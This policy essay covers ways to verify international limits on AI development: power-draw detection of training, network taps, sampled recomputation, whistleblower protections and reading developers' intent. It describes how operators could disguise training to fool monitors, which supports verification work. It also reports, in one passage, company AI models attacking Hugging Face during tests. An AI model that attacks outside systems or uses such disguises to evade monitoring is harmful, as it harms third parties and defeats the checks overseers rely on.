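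The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling as algorithms improve. A 2024 estimate put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the first rate, or about 280 at the second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, so those with the most chips should usually stay ahead. An observer who wants to know who has the most capable AI may therefore only need to watch the largest users of compute. But if a particular ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the search has to extend to smaller sites each year as algorithms improve.

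Research can take even less compute than training. Barnett (2025), whom Scher cites, estimates that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations. About two-thirds took less than 10^22 operations, the level at which a draft treaty from MIRI would have inspectors start checking training code. These findings are early and have many caveats, but they suggest that compute monitoring would miss much of the research.

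The main reply is that ideas still have to work at scale. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. A project trying to advance the frontier would therefore need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect. It isn't clear how much bigger, because studies disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated AI research.

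Those bigger experiments don't have to take place in a hidden building either. A developer could try out ideas on a few unregistered chips and then test the best ideas in a known data centre. Outsiders would have no secret site large enough to find, so detection would depend on checking what the known chips were being used for.

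## Can inspectors tell what a known data centre is doing?

Inspectors can learn very little about what a known data centre is doing from a visit alone. The same chips can serve customers, train a new model and run research experiments in a single day, and they look the same throughout. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

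The owner has good reasons to refuse those tools. The chips hold its model weights, proprietary code and customers' private conversations. If the inspectors work for a rival state, the owner must worry that their equipment will be used to steal some of this, and the inspectors must worry that the owner has tampered with anything it controls. Much of the difficulty of chip-use verification (checking what known AI chips are doing) comes from this mutual distrust.

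### Reading the power cable

A meter on a power cable can show what kind of work a chip is doing without access to the owner's code or data, and the owner's software can't falsify its readings. This is possible because training has phases that inference lacks. After the model processes some data in training, the chip works out how to correct the model's errors and then updates the weights. The update causes a brief dip in power.

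In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip at Amodo Design, a company that hosts chips fitted with sensors for security research. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen.

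Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the others. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) had achieved similar accuracy on undisguised training using readings that chips report about themselves, but their detection rate fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. An operator who controls the software could also fake those readings.

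Classifiers like these need examples of training, and they do best against disguises included in those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only recordings of the current during declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It raises an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings. On an H200 GPU at Amodo, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

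The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though the recordings are too short to estimate the rate reliably. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, and ordinary non-AI computing set off the monitor almost continuously.

The method depends heavily on honest recordings. When Kimpson left out a type of declared work, the monitor raised an alarm for almost the whole time that work was running, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But when the recordings included some training, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and miss hidden training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally run some training themselves to check that the monitor still detects it. Kimpson found that even this test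 can give false reassurance unless it closely resembles the work an operator might hide. The experiment used only one chip and a very small model.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one for every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains that chips training together alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Its detector follows this rhythm as the rhythm speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector caught at least 87% of such runs over a day.

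In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. Forcing cheats to use that much more compute would be useful even if some escaped detection. However, the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If we ignore cooling and other overheads, and assume the chip has time to spare, the most hidden work that a meter can't rule out is:

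hidden operations = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy cost of a declared operation) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

As an invented example, suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.5. The operator could hide up to 100 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40 operations while keeping its total energy use plausible for the declared work.

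Kimpson and his co-authors calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. Inspectors could lower the limit to about 6% with several additional restrictions, but these include the ability to re-run the declared work under known conditions, so a power meter is more useful as a supplement to recomputation than as a replacement.

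### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors could check an operator's logs by repeating some of the work, but the operator won't want to show them the logs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, proposes a way around this:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. They turn it into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data.
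2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed computing facility on its own premises.
4. Computers there check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same inputs and compare the outputs.
5. If everything matches, the inspectors learn only that the sample passed.

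The operator can't change a record afterwards, because the record would no longer match its hash. It also can't make only the inspected records accurate, because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose.

Random sampling makes this affordable. If an operator falsely reports a fraction f of its work and inspectors check n random items perfectly, then:

chance of catching at least one false item = 1 − (1 − f)^n

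For f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The same 300 checks would be enough for a million records or a trillion. Smaller fractions take more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1%.

These figures assume that the log is complete and the recomputation reliable. The following table shows how 300 checks would perform if either assumption failed:

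| Situation | Chance that an honest operator has a mismatch | Chance that an operator misreporting 1% has one |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, perfect recomputation | 0% | 95% |
| The false work never enters the log | 0% | 0% |
| Recomputation notices only 1 false item in 10 | 0% | 26% |
| Recomputation wrongly rejects 1% of honest items | 95% | 99.8% |

If the false work never enters the log, more samples don't help, because every item the inspectors could choose is genuine. If recomputation wrongly rejects genuine items, inspectors are almost as likely to find at least one mismatch with an honest operator as with a dishonest one. They could count mismatches instead, but they would expect about three from the honest operator and six from the dishonest one, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

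Real recomputation has errors like these, because a model can give slightly different outputs when rerun on the same input. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes would let about 1% of a server's output deviate without raising suspicion.

A mismatch also has several possible causes, including cheating, a software error and a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. An agreement could quickly collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheat could blame its violations on malfunctions. The system overview recommends agreeing in advance on how an investigation would escalate, though it does not settle the details.

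Even imperfect checks may deter cheating. The same draft borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A 50% chance of exposure might deter a state with a lot to lose, especially if it faced that risk every month.

### Tapping the network

The log is complete only if the devices on the cables, called network taps, capture all the traffic. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres, either at the boundary with the outside world or on the connections inside.

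Both sides would have to trust the taps, but it is very hard to make a chip that rival states will trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in ways that are almost undetectable, even with an electron microscope. According to the system overview, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with all but extremely simple chips.

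Cankaya, Kryś and their colleagues have designed a tap that avoids the problem. A glass splitter divides the light in an optical cable, so the operator receives an exact copy of whatever the inspectors' device sends and can confirm that it contains only hashes. A piece of glass is much easier for both sides to inspect than a processor. The device also rewrites the parts of network messages where an operator could hide data. So far it is only a design, but its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

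A tap at the boundary makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but doesn't directly prevent the work. The scheme also needs guards, cameras and other sensors, because otherwise someone could carry the results out on a drive or transmit them by radio. Taps between the chips could record more of the work itself, but they would have to handle far more data.

Inspectors could also measure the amount of traffic, without reading any of it, to help tell training from inference. Chips exchange huge updates during standard training but mostly text during inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that racks of servers exchange data at about 400 gigabytes per second, while a rack serving text might need less than 100 kilobytes per second. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 10-gigabyte update would take about 28 hours to send, and a frontier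 training run needs thousands of updates. For this reason, the agreement in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would remove the fast connections between racks.

However, models can be trained with much less communication between groups of chips. In experiments by Google, the groups exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss of performance. A strict limit on traffic would also interfere with legitimate services that handle video. Such limits would probably slow some kinds of training a lot, but they are weak evidence that no training is taking place.

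### Accounting for all the memory and computation

Recomputation can confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done other work as well. To check for this, inspectors can measure the chip time needed for a sample of the declared requests, scale it up to all the requests and compare the total with the data centre's capacity. For example, 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests need 228,000, up to 12,000 chip-hours (5%) could have gone to other work. The method gives a useful limit on undeclared work only if declared work keeps the chips busy, because it can't distinguish idle time from hidden work.

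Inspectors could check memory in a similar way. They would have the chips fill their spare memory with random-looking data that takes a while to generate, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. A chip can answer quickly only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. But a small model of 1 gigabyte would occupy only about 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the memory to rule it out.

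The same technique could prove that an operator had wiped its chips before reloading an approved model. In Amodo Design's first test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping long-term storage outside the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, but frequent wipes would still interrupt the service.

### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

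Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and lets the chip issue a signed statement about what it is running. From that statement, an inspector could learn that a chip ran an approved program without seeing the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this good enough for low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, it expects governments would have to invest heavily in data-centre security and verification equipment. A rival state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the manufacturer's government.

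A zero-knowledge proof requires much less trust. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without learning the secret inputs, such as a model's weights. The main drawback is the amount of computing it takes. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the output it covers, an operator that sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs could prove only one output in a billion.

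Inspectors need to check only a random sample of the computation, so a small number of proofs could still be enough. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a month, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. One proof per billion tokens would give 480,000 checks a month, enough for a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.0006% of its tokens. At Google's scale, that is still about 3 billion tokens, and the proofs may take more computation than this suggests because each token depends on the text before it. A proof also covers only the computation that the operator chose to prove, so inspectors would still need taps or another way to find undeclared work.

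### Is it enough to check inference?

Many proposals concentrate on checking inference. An agreement might pause large training runs but let companies continue to serve customers. Inspectors would then mainly have to confirm that the chips were running approved models, which is easier than checking training. A few hundred chips can serve a model without much outside communication, so inspectors can put network taps around a small group and record fairly little data. A training run may involve an entire data centre, with much more data passing between the chips.

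Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists, and argue for using zero-knowledge proofs to fill this gap. In the meantime, supporters of inference checks hope to use them to show that no training is taking place. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose limiting how much data and computation any single output can depend on. An ordinary answer needs an approved model, a small input and a little computation, while a large training run would need about a million times more data or computation.

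The main objection is that training has come to look more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts is itself inference, and it takes up a large share of the compute. A developer might therefore do most of the work for a forbidden training run on monitored chips and need only a small hidden site for the rest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that, for this reason, the inference checks in existing prototypes would hardly slow training at all. Its author, who had looked into the question for about a week, would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if inspectors met at least one of three conditions:

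- They account for more than 95% of the computation or memory.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They recompute outputs so accurately that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of the traffic.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Recomputation would have to become about 100 times more precise, and even a 43-minute wipe would be too slow. The author expected any one of these measures to hold back training for at least a year with current algorithms, but did not predict this for a period when AI was rapidly inventing better algorithms. In a later note, the author was more hopeful and thought that memory checks and recomputation were probably workable, and that someone would probably build prototypes of some of the measures within months.

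Whether inspectors need to understand the training they find depends on what an agreement allows. If it bans all large training runs, they don't, because any large computation they can't explain is grounds for an investigation. If it permits some training, for example to make models safer, they need to know which data and methods the developer used, and checks on inference can't reveal that. It seems sensible to develop inference checks first, but governments shouldn't assume that the same equipment can enforce an agreement that permits some training.

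### A few years of serious effort

The best-known optimistic assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin initiative. It concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would install simple verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, to check private records. Its summary of which agreements would become verifiable assumes five years of work.

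They reached this conclusion despite making the pessimistic assumptions that developers could split training between small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that an agreement might have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. They had therefore already considered difficulties of this kind.

The 2026 experiments raise more practical doubts. The most impressive power measurements come from a single chip, the results for whole buildings come from simulations, and the tap that needs no trusted chip is still only a design. Lucid Computing, a start-up that also works on chip verification, does not appear to have published comparable measurements. These gaps don't refute the Oxford forecast, which doesn't depend on any one of these methods, but they suggest that most of the few years it predicts are still to come.

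The effort is growing from a small base. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. If the forecast period starts only when governments commit serious money and open real data centres for testing, it may barely have started.

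All these methods also work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Cankaya, Kryś and their colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computers out of their design. Hidden sites would also weaken the checks at known ones. The 95% condition assumes that a developer has about 5% of its compute in secret data centres. If the developer had more, it could do more of a forbidden training run there, and inspectors could miss the run even if they accounted for every monitored chip.

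## Would employees expose a secret project?

Satellites and power meters may miss a hidden data centre, but the people who work there know it exists and may also know its purpose. A power reading can show that chips are training a model, but only someone who heard the managers' reasons can explain whether they want the model for attack or defence.

Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective at detecting covert projects. One reason is that useful research can be done on a few chips, with almost no physical evidence, while the experts are easier to track because perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier development. Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, intercept communications, and talk to researchers and people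 close to them. Both methods already exist, whereas chip-use verification needs much more development. But Scher's ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and there is no public record of hidden AI projects to test it against.

For a disclosure to work, an employee has to know about the project, recognise that it is dangerous, dare to speak, reach someone who can act, and convince that person. The project can stay secret if any of these steps fails.

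### Knowing about the danger

In a company with good security, many employees see only their own part of the work. Someone who prepares training data may not know what the finished model can do. People who see more can still misjudge the danger, particularly when it comes from a gradual acceleration of research. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview in April 2026, Redwood Research guessed that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 times.

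Employees may also agree on the facts but disagree about the danger. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises Mills's November Axios account of worried staff at the two companies. Some insiders thought the problems with unreleased models could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. An employee who expects the problems to be fixed may see no reason to report them.

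### Daring to speak

An employee who speaks out risks losing a job and perhaps a lot of money. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) lists restrictive non-disclosure agreements and the loss of company shares among the threats. It also cites "A Right to Warn", a 2024 open letter in which former staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for better protection and argued that employees are often the only people who can see a company's internal practices.

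According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's agreements caused a public row in July 2024 when insiders complained that they appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published a whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer found few specific guarantees in the policy, and noted that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that those dismissed could lose lucrative payouts.

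California's SB 53 now restricts such contracts. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not prevent a "covered" employee from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules, or punish the employee for doing so. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

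Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this could mean a small safety team or a large share of the staff, and that courts may have to decide. Protection depends on both the person and the subject of the report:

| Who reports | A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | A violation of SB 53 |
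|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Not protected | Protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |

The right to report violations may be the more useful one for exposing a hidden project at a known company, because a large developer that conceals dangerous work may well have made a false public statement about its risks, which any employee can report.

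SB 53's protection for employees has several gaps. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it meets the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge for a new technology. The state can fine a developer only $10,000 per violation for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. The rules apply only to developers above the law's compute threshold. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known developers above it, OpenAI and xAI, so employees elsewhere might not know whether the law protected them.

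California's AI law exempts lawful federal activity, which could leave staff on a secret government project without protection if they report its dangers. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that lawful activity can still be dangerous, as the atomic tests in Nevada were.

Some other laws are broader. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and applies to serious danger to even one person, and that the European Union's directive also protects whistleblowers' family members. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress protect AI whistleblowers by law.

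Rewards could also encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers this a direct model for AI. But the same share of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty would be only $100,000–300,000, which might not make up for the shares an employee would lose. A reward based on fines would also do little for someone in a foreign state's secret programme. Scher suggests offering them asylum that extends to their families.

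### Reaching someone who can act

Employees often begin by telling their managers, who may do nothing. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates, and the workers said that no extra security followed. The public learned of the emails on 29 September, about two months after the attack.

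SB 53 is meant to make internal warnings harder to ignore. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused in a report doesn't receive it. This could get a warning past an unhelpful manager, but the board doesn't have to act on it. Who runs the channel also matters. The publication Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

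An employee can go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority instead. LawAI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. It also wants the state to hire specialists who can evaluate what employees report. SB 53 does not protect employees who report to journalists, even though journalists have brought some of the most important warnings to the public.

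### A smaller circle of people who know

All of this assumes that a secret project needs many people, but *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) argues that it may not. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. The essay describes a secret one as somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

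A company might want secrecy to avoid provoking rivals, attracting spies or losing control of its models to its government. At present, hundreds of people would notice that research was accelerating, but if AI systems did most of the work, a few senior scientists could direct thousands of them. AI systems have no friends outside the company to tell, and the company can monitor everything they write. It could also use AI to monitor its human staff for leaks.

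A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each of n people independently has a chance p of exposing the project within a year, then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 99% with 1,000 people, 39% with 100, and 5% with 10. The last figure may be too high, because a company would choose those ten people partly for their loyalty.

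The essay also argues that the public might not believe an alarm. If an employee announced that the company's AI was massively speeding up research, people might dismiss it as hype because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A report that an AI had caused real harm would have a slightly better chance of being taken seriously, according to the essay. A commenter on the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large set of internal messages. The essay's author later became somewhat more optimistic that whistleblowers could make credible claims.

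There are several replies to the argument:

- **Capital.** The essay's rough central guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10–100 billion, and investors like to see products and growth. The company could keep selling weaker models, but it might still have to tell investors about the stronger ones. In 2026, for example, Anthropic told investors about the progress it expected from future models.
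- **Customers.** A company may need many people to use its latest model in order to improve it. This reply is weaker if the model's main job is AI research, which the company can observe in-house.
- **Competition.** The commenter expected rivals' cheap models to reduce the value of a secret lead. If only one or two companies could achieve an intelligence explosion, governments would also know whom to watch. The author replied that perhaps three might attempt it at once, and that the argument didn't depend on there being only one.
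- **Foreign intelligence.** Spies, particularly China's, would probably discover the project anyway, so the company's own government would have less reason to insist on secrecy. But a foreign agency might not tell the public what it had found.
- **Staff.** So far, AI research still takes a lot of people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, so this reply may not hold for long.

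### What staff said in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of whether outsiders believe insiders. Redwood Research's response to Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure shows how an alarming claim can fail to convince a careful reader. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it surveyed its staff, and outsiders couldn't try the model. Redwood's own low-confidence guess was that AI help was worth as much as having staff work about 1.55 times as fast. With its preferred assumptions, the effect on progress is:

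pace of AI progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × (staff speed-up)^0.55

The fixed third represents progress from larger training runs, on the assumption that faster staff wouldn't affect it. A fourfold speed-up makes the pace about 1.75 times the old one, and a 1.55-fold speed-up makes it about 1.2 times.

In June, Anthropic published more figures on its acceleration. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, described the figures as self-reported and unaudited, and noted that they came days after the company filed to go public. These were sensible reasons for doubt, but they would have applied equally to a true alarm.

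The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It warned that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the letter as unmistakable evidence that many staff expected research to accelerate soon.

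One hundred days after the letter, METR published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That is much closer to the factor of 1.75 implied by Anthropic's April claim than to the 1.2 implied by Redwood's guess. Redwood may still have been right about April, because Anthropic's models improved over the following six months. METR found the acceleration that the staff had feared, but not the full automation. Still, the staff had been right about the direction, and Mowshowitz wondered why so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised.

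This is only weak evidence about what would happen in a secret project, because the signatories didn't have to defy their employers. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes supportive statements from both companies. A company that wanted to hide its acceleration would be very unlikely to encourage its staff to sign.

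The unauthorised disclosures are a better test. The employees who described OpenAI's ignored warnings were not allowed to speak publicly, but they had emails that reporters could read. Mills's account named no employees but drew on more than two dozen sources. Some politicians took it seriously. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". The attack on Hugging Face caused visible harm and had already started a global debate about AI safety, as the 2025 essay's reasoning would suggest.

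These cases show that staff at large companies sometimes reveal what their employers want to keep private. The cases can't show how often this happens, because outsiders don't know about the secrets that employees have kept. Both companies also had many employees and regular contact with journalists, which a small state project would not have.

### Asking people directly

If inspectors knew whom to interview, they could question researchers and officials instead of waiting for someone to volunteer. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Someone too frightened to contact a regulator might answer a direct question truthfully, especially in private. Inspectors could also compare the accounts of people who worked on different parts of a project, much as METR checked interviews at Anthropic against internal data.

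An agreement could also require signed attestations. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions could periodically confirm that their organisation was not doing or planning forbidden research. US law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations are cheap, and they force a dishonest company either to involve more people in the lie or to keep the signatories ignorant. A highly competent organisation could do either, so Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against one.

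Lie detectors are even less dependable. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, despite a lack of good evidence that the tests work for screening. Even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly people outside the project if only a small share of researchers worked on it (the base-rate problem). Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 researchers work on a hidden project, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It would flag 16 people from the project and about 1,500 others.

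## Can a developer's intent be read from its words, actions and spending?

An employee who exposes a secret project may not know what it is for. Its leaders know, but they can lie or keep quiet.

Even if outsiders infer a developer's intent correctly, that intent can later change. A company might build a hacking model to test its own defences and sell it to an army two years later. An organisation can also have several intentions at once, so there may be no single intent to infer. An AI company's chief executive might support a training run to beat rivals, while its safety researchers support the same run to study a dangerous model before anyone else builds one.

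Some research is also dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. Vaccine designers and people who want a biological weapon could both use a model that predicts how a virus will evolve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, honest and dishonest developers can both give defence as their reason for building almost any dangerous capability.

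The two purposes usually lead to different behaviour later. A defender who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it, while an attacker keeps it secret. Observers can therefore learn more about intent from how a developer uses a capability than from the research behind it, but by then the capability already exists.

### Aims and by-products

A developer may aim at a dangerous capability or merely foresee that one will appear. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), illustrates the difference with two bomber pilots. One wants to kill children to break the enemy's morale. The other wants to destroy a weapons factory and knows the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only the first would change his plans to make sure they did.

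Observers could also look at what a developer does when a capability fails to appear. A company that wants a model to break into networks will collect more data on hacking and try again, while one that expected the skill only as a by-product of better coding will not. The best evidence would be internal targets and training data, which outsiders rarely see.

Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy treats faster AI development as a foreseen by-product. He thinks the company can raise the industry's safety standards more effectively if it leads, but accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic intends this acceleration or only tolerates it matters when judging the company's character, but the acceleration is equally dangerous in both cases.

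### Which signals deserve belief?

Political scientists have studied similar problems for decades, because states must guess each other's intentions. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a promise, has an agreed meaning, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest actor. An index is evidence that observers believe is inherently tied to an actor's abilities or intentions, such as a private message that a spy intercepts. Indices are harder to fake, though an actor who knows what observers are watching may try.

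Jervis added in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, and to see other people's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. US analysts fitted new evidence to their existing beliefs about Iraq before the 2003 war. Someone who already distrusts an AI company may mistake bad paperwork for a plot.

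James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways for leaders to become more believable. They can sink costs by spending something they can't recover whatever happens next, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, in which case they lose little unless they back down.

An expensive action isn't automatically informative, however. For a signal to separate honest actors from those with something to hide, it has to satisfy this condition:

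cost to an honest actor < value of being believed < cost to a concealing actor

Suppose a company would gain $100 million if a government believed it had no secret project. Letting auditors inspect all its computers would cost an honest company $20 million. A company with a secret project would pay the same $20 million and also expect to lose $300 million when the auditors found the project. Only the honest company would agree, so its agreement would be strong evidence. A press release would cost either company almost nothing, so both would issue one. If the government asked for a long pause that cost either company $150 million, both would refuse.

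Observers don't always use the evidence that this theory recommends. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged the intentions of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged those of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, such as those from meetings with their counterparts. Intelligence services concentrated on the other side's military capabilities, which they had the expertise to track. In AI, a minister might trust a chief executive after a frank conversation, while an intelligence agency might infer a hostile plan from a count of chips.

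Sebastian Rosato doubts that better evidence would help much. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that great powers can almost never be confident that another's intentions are benign, because they can't know what its leaders are thinking and most of what those leaders do fits both good and bad intentions. He finds that the United States and the Soviet Union remained uncertain about each other's intentions even as the Cold War ended. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues instead that Soviet concessions in that period built trust, because a state bent on expansion would have given up too much by making them. One such concession was the cut of 500,000 troops that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988.

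Part of this disagreement is about how much certainty observers need. A regulator deciding whether to inspect a company only needs evidence that shifts its estimate of the company's intent, and costly signals can provide that. Rosato's argument is more worrying for a state that might not survive a mistake about a rival's intentions.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They describe four kinds of costly signal, shown here with possible examples:

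| Kind of signal | When the actor pays | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Promising to stop training at a stated danger threshold |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the cost | Holding back a finished model that customers would buy |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, over a long period | Hosting outside evaluators for years |
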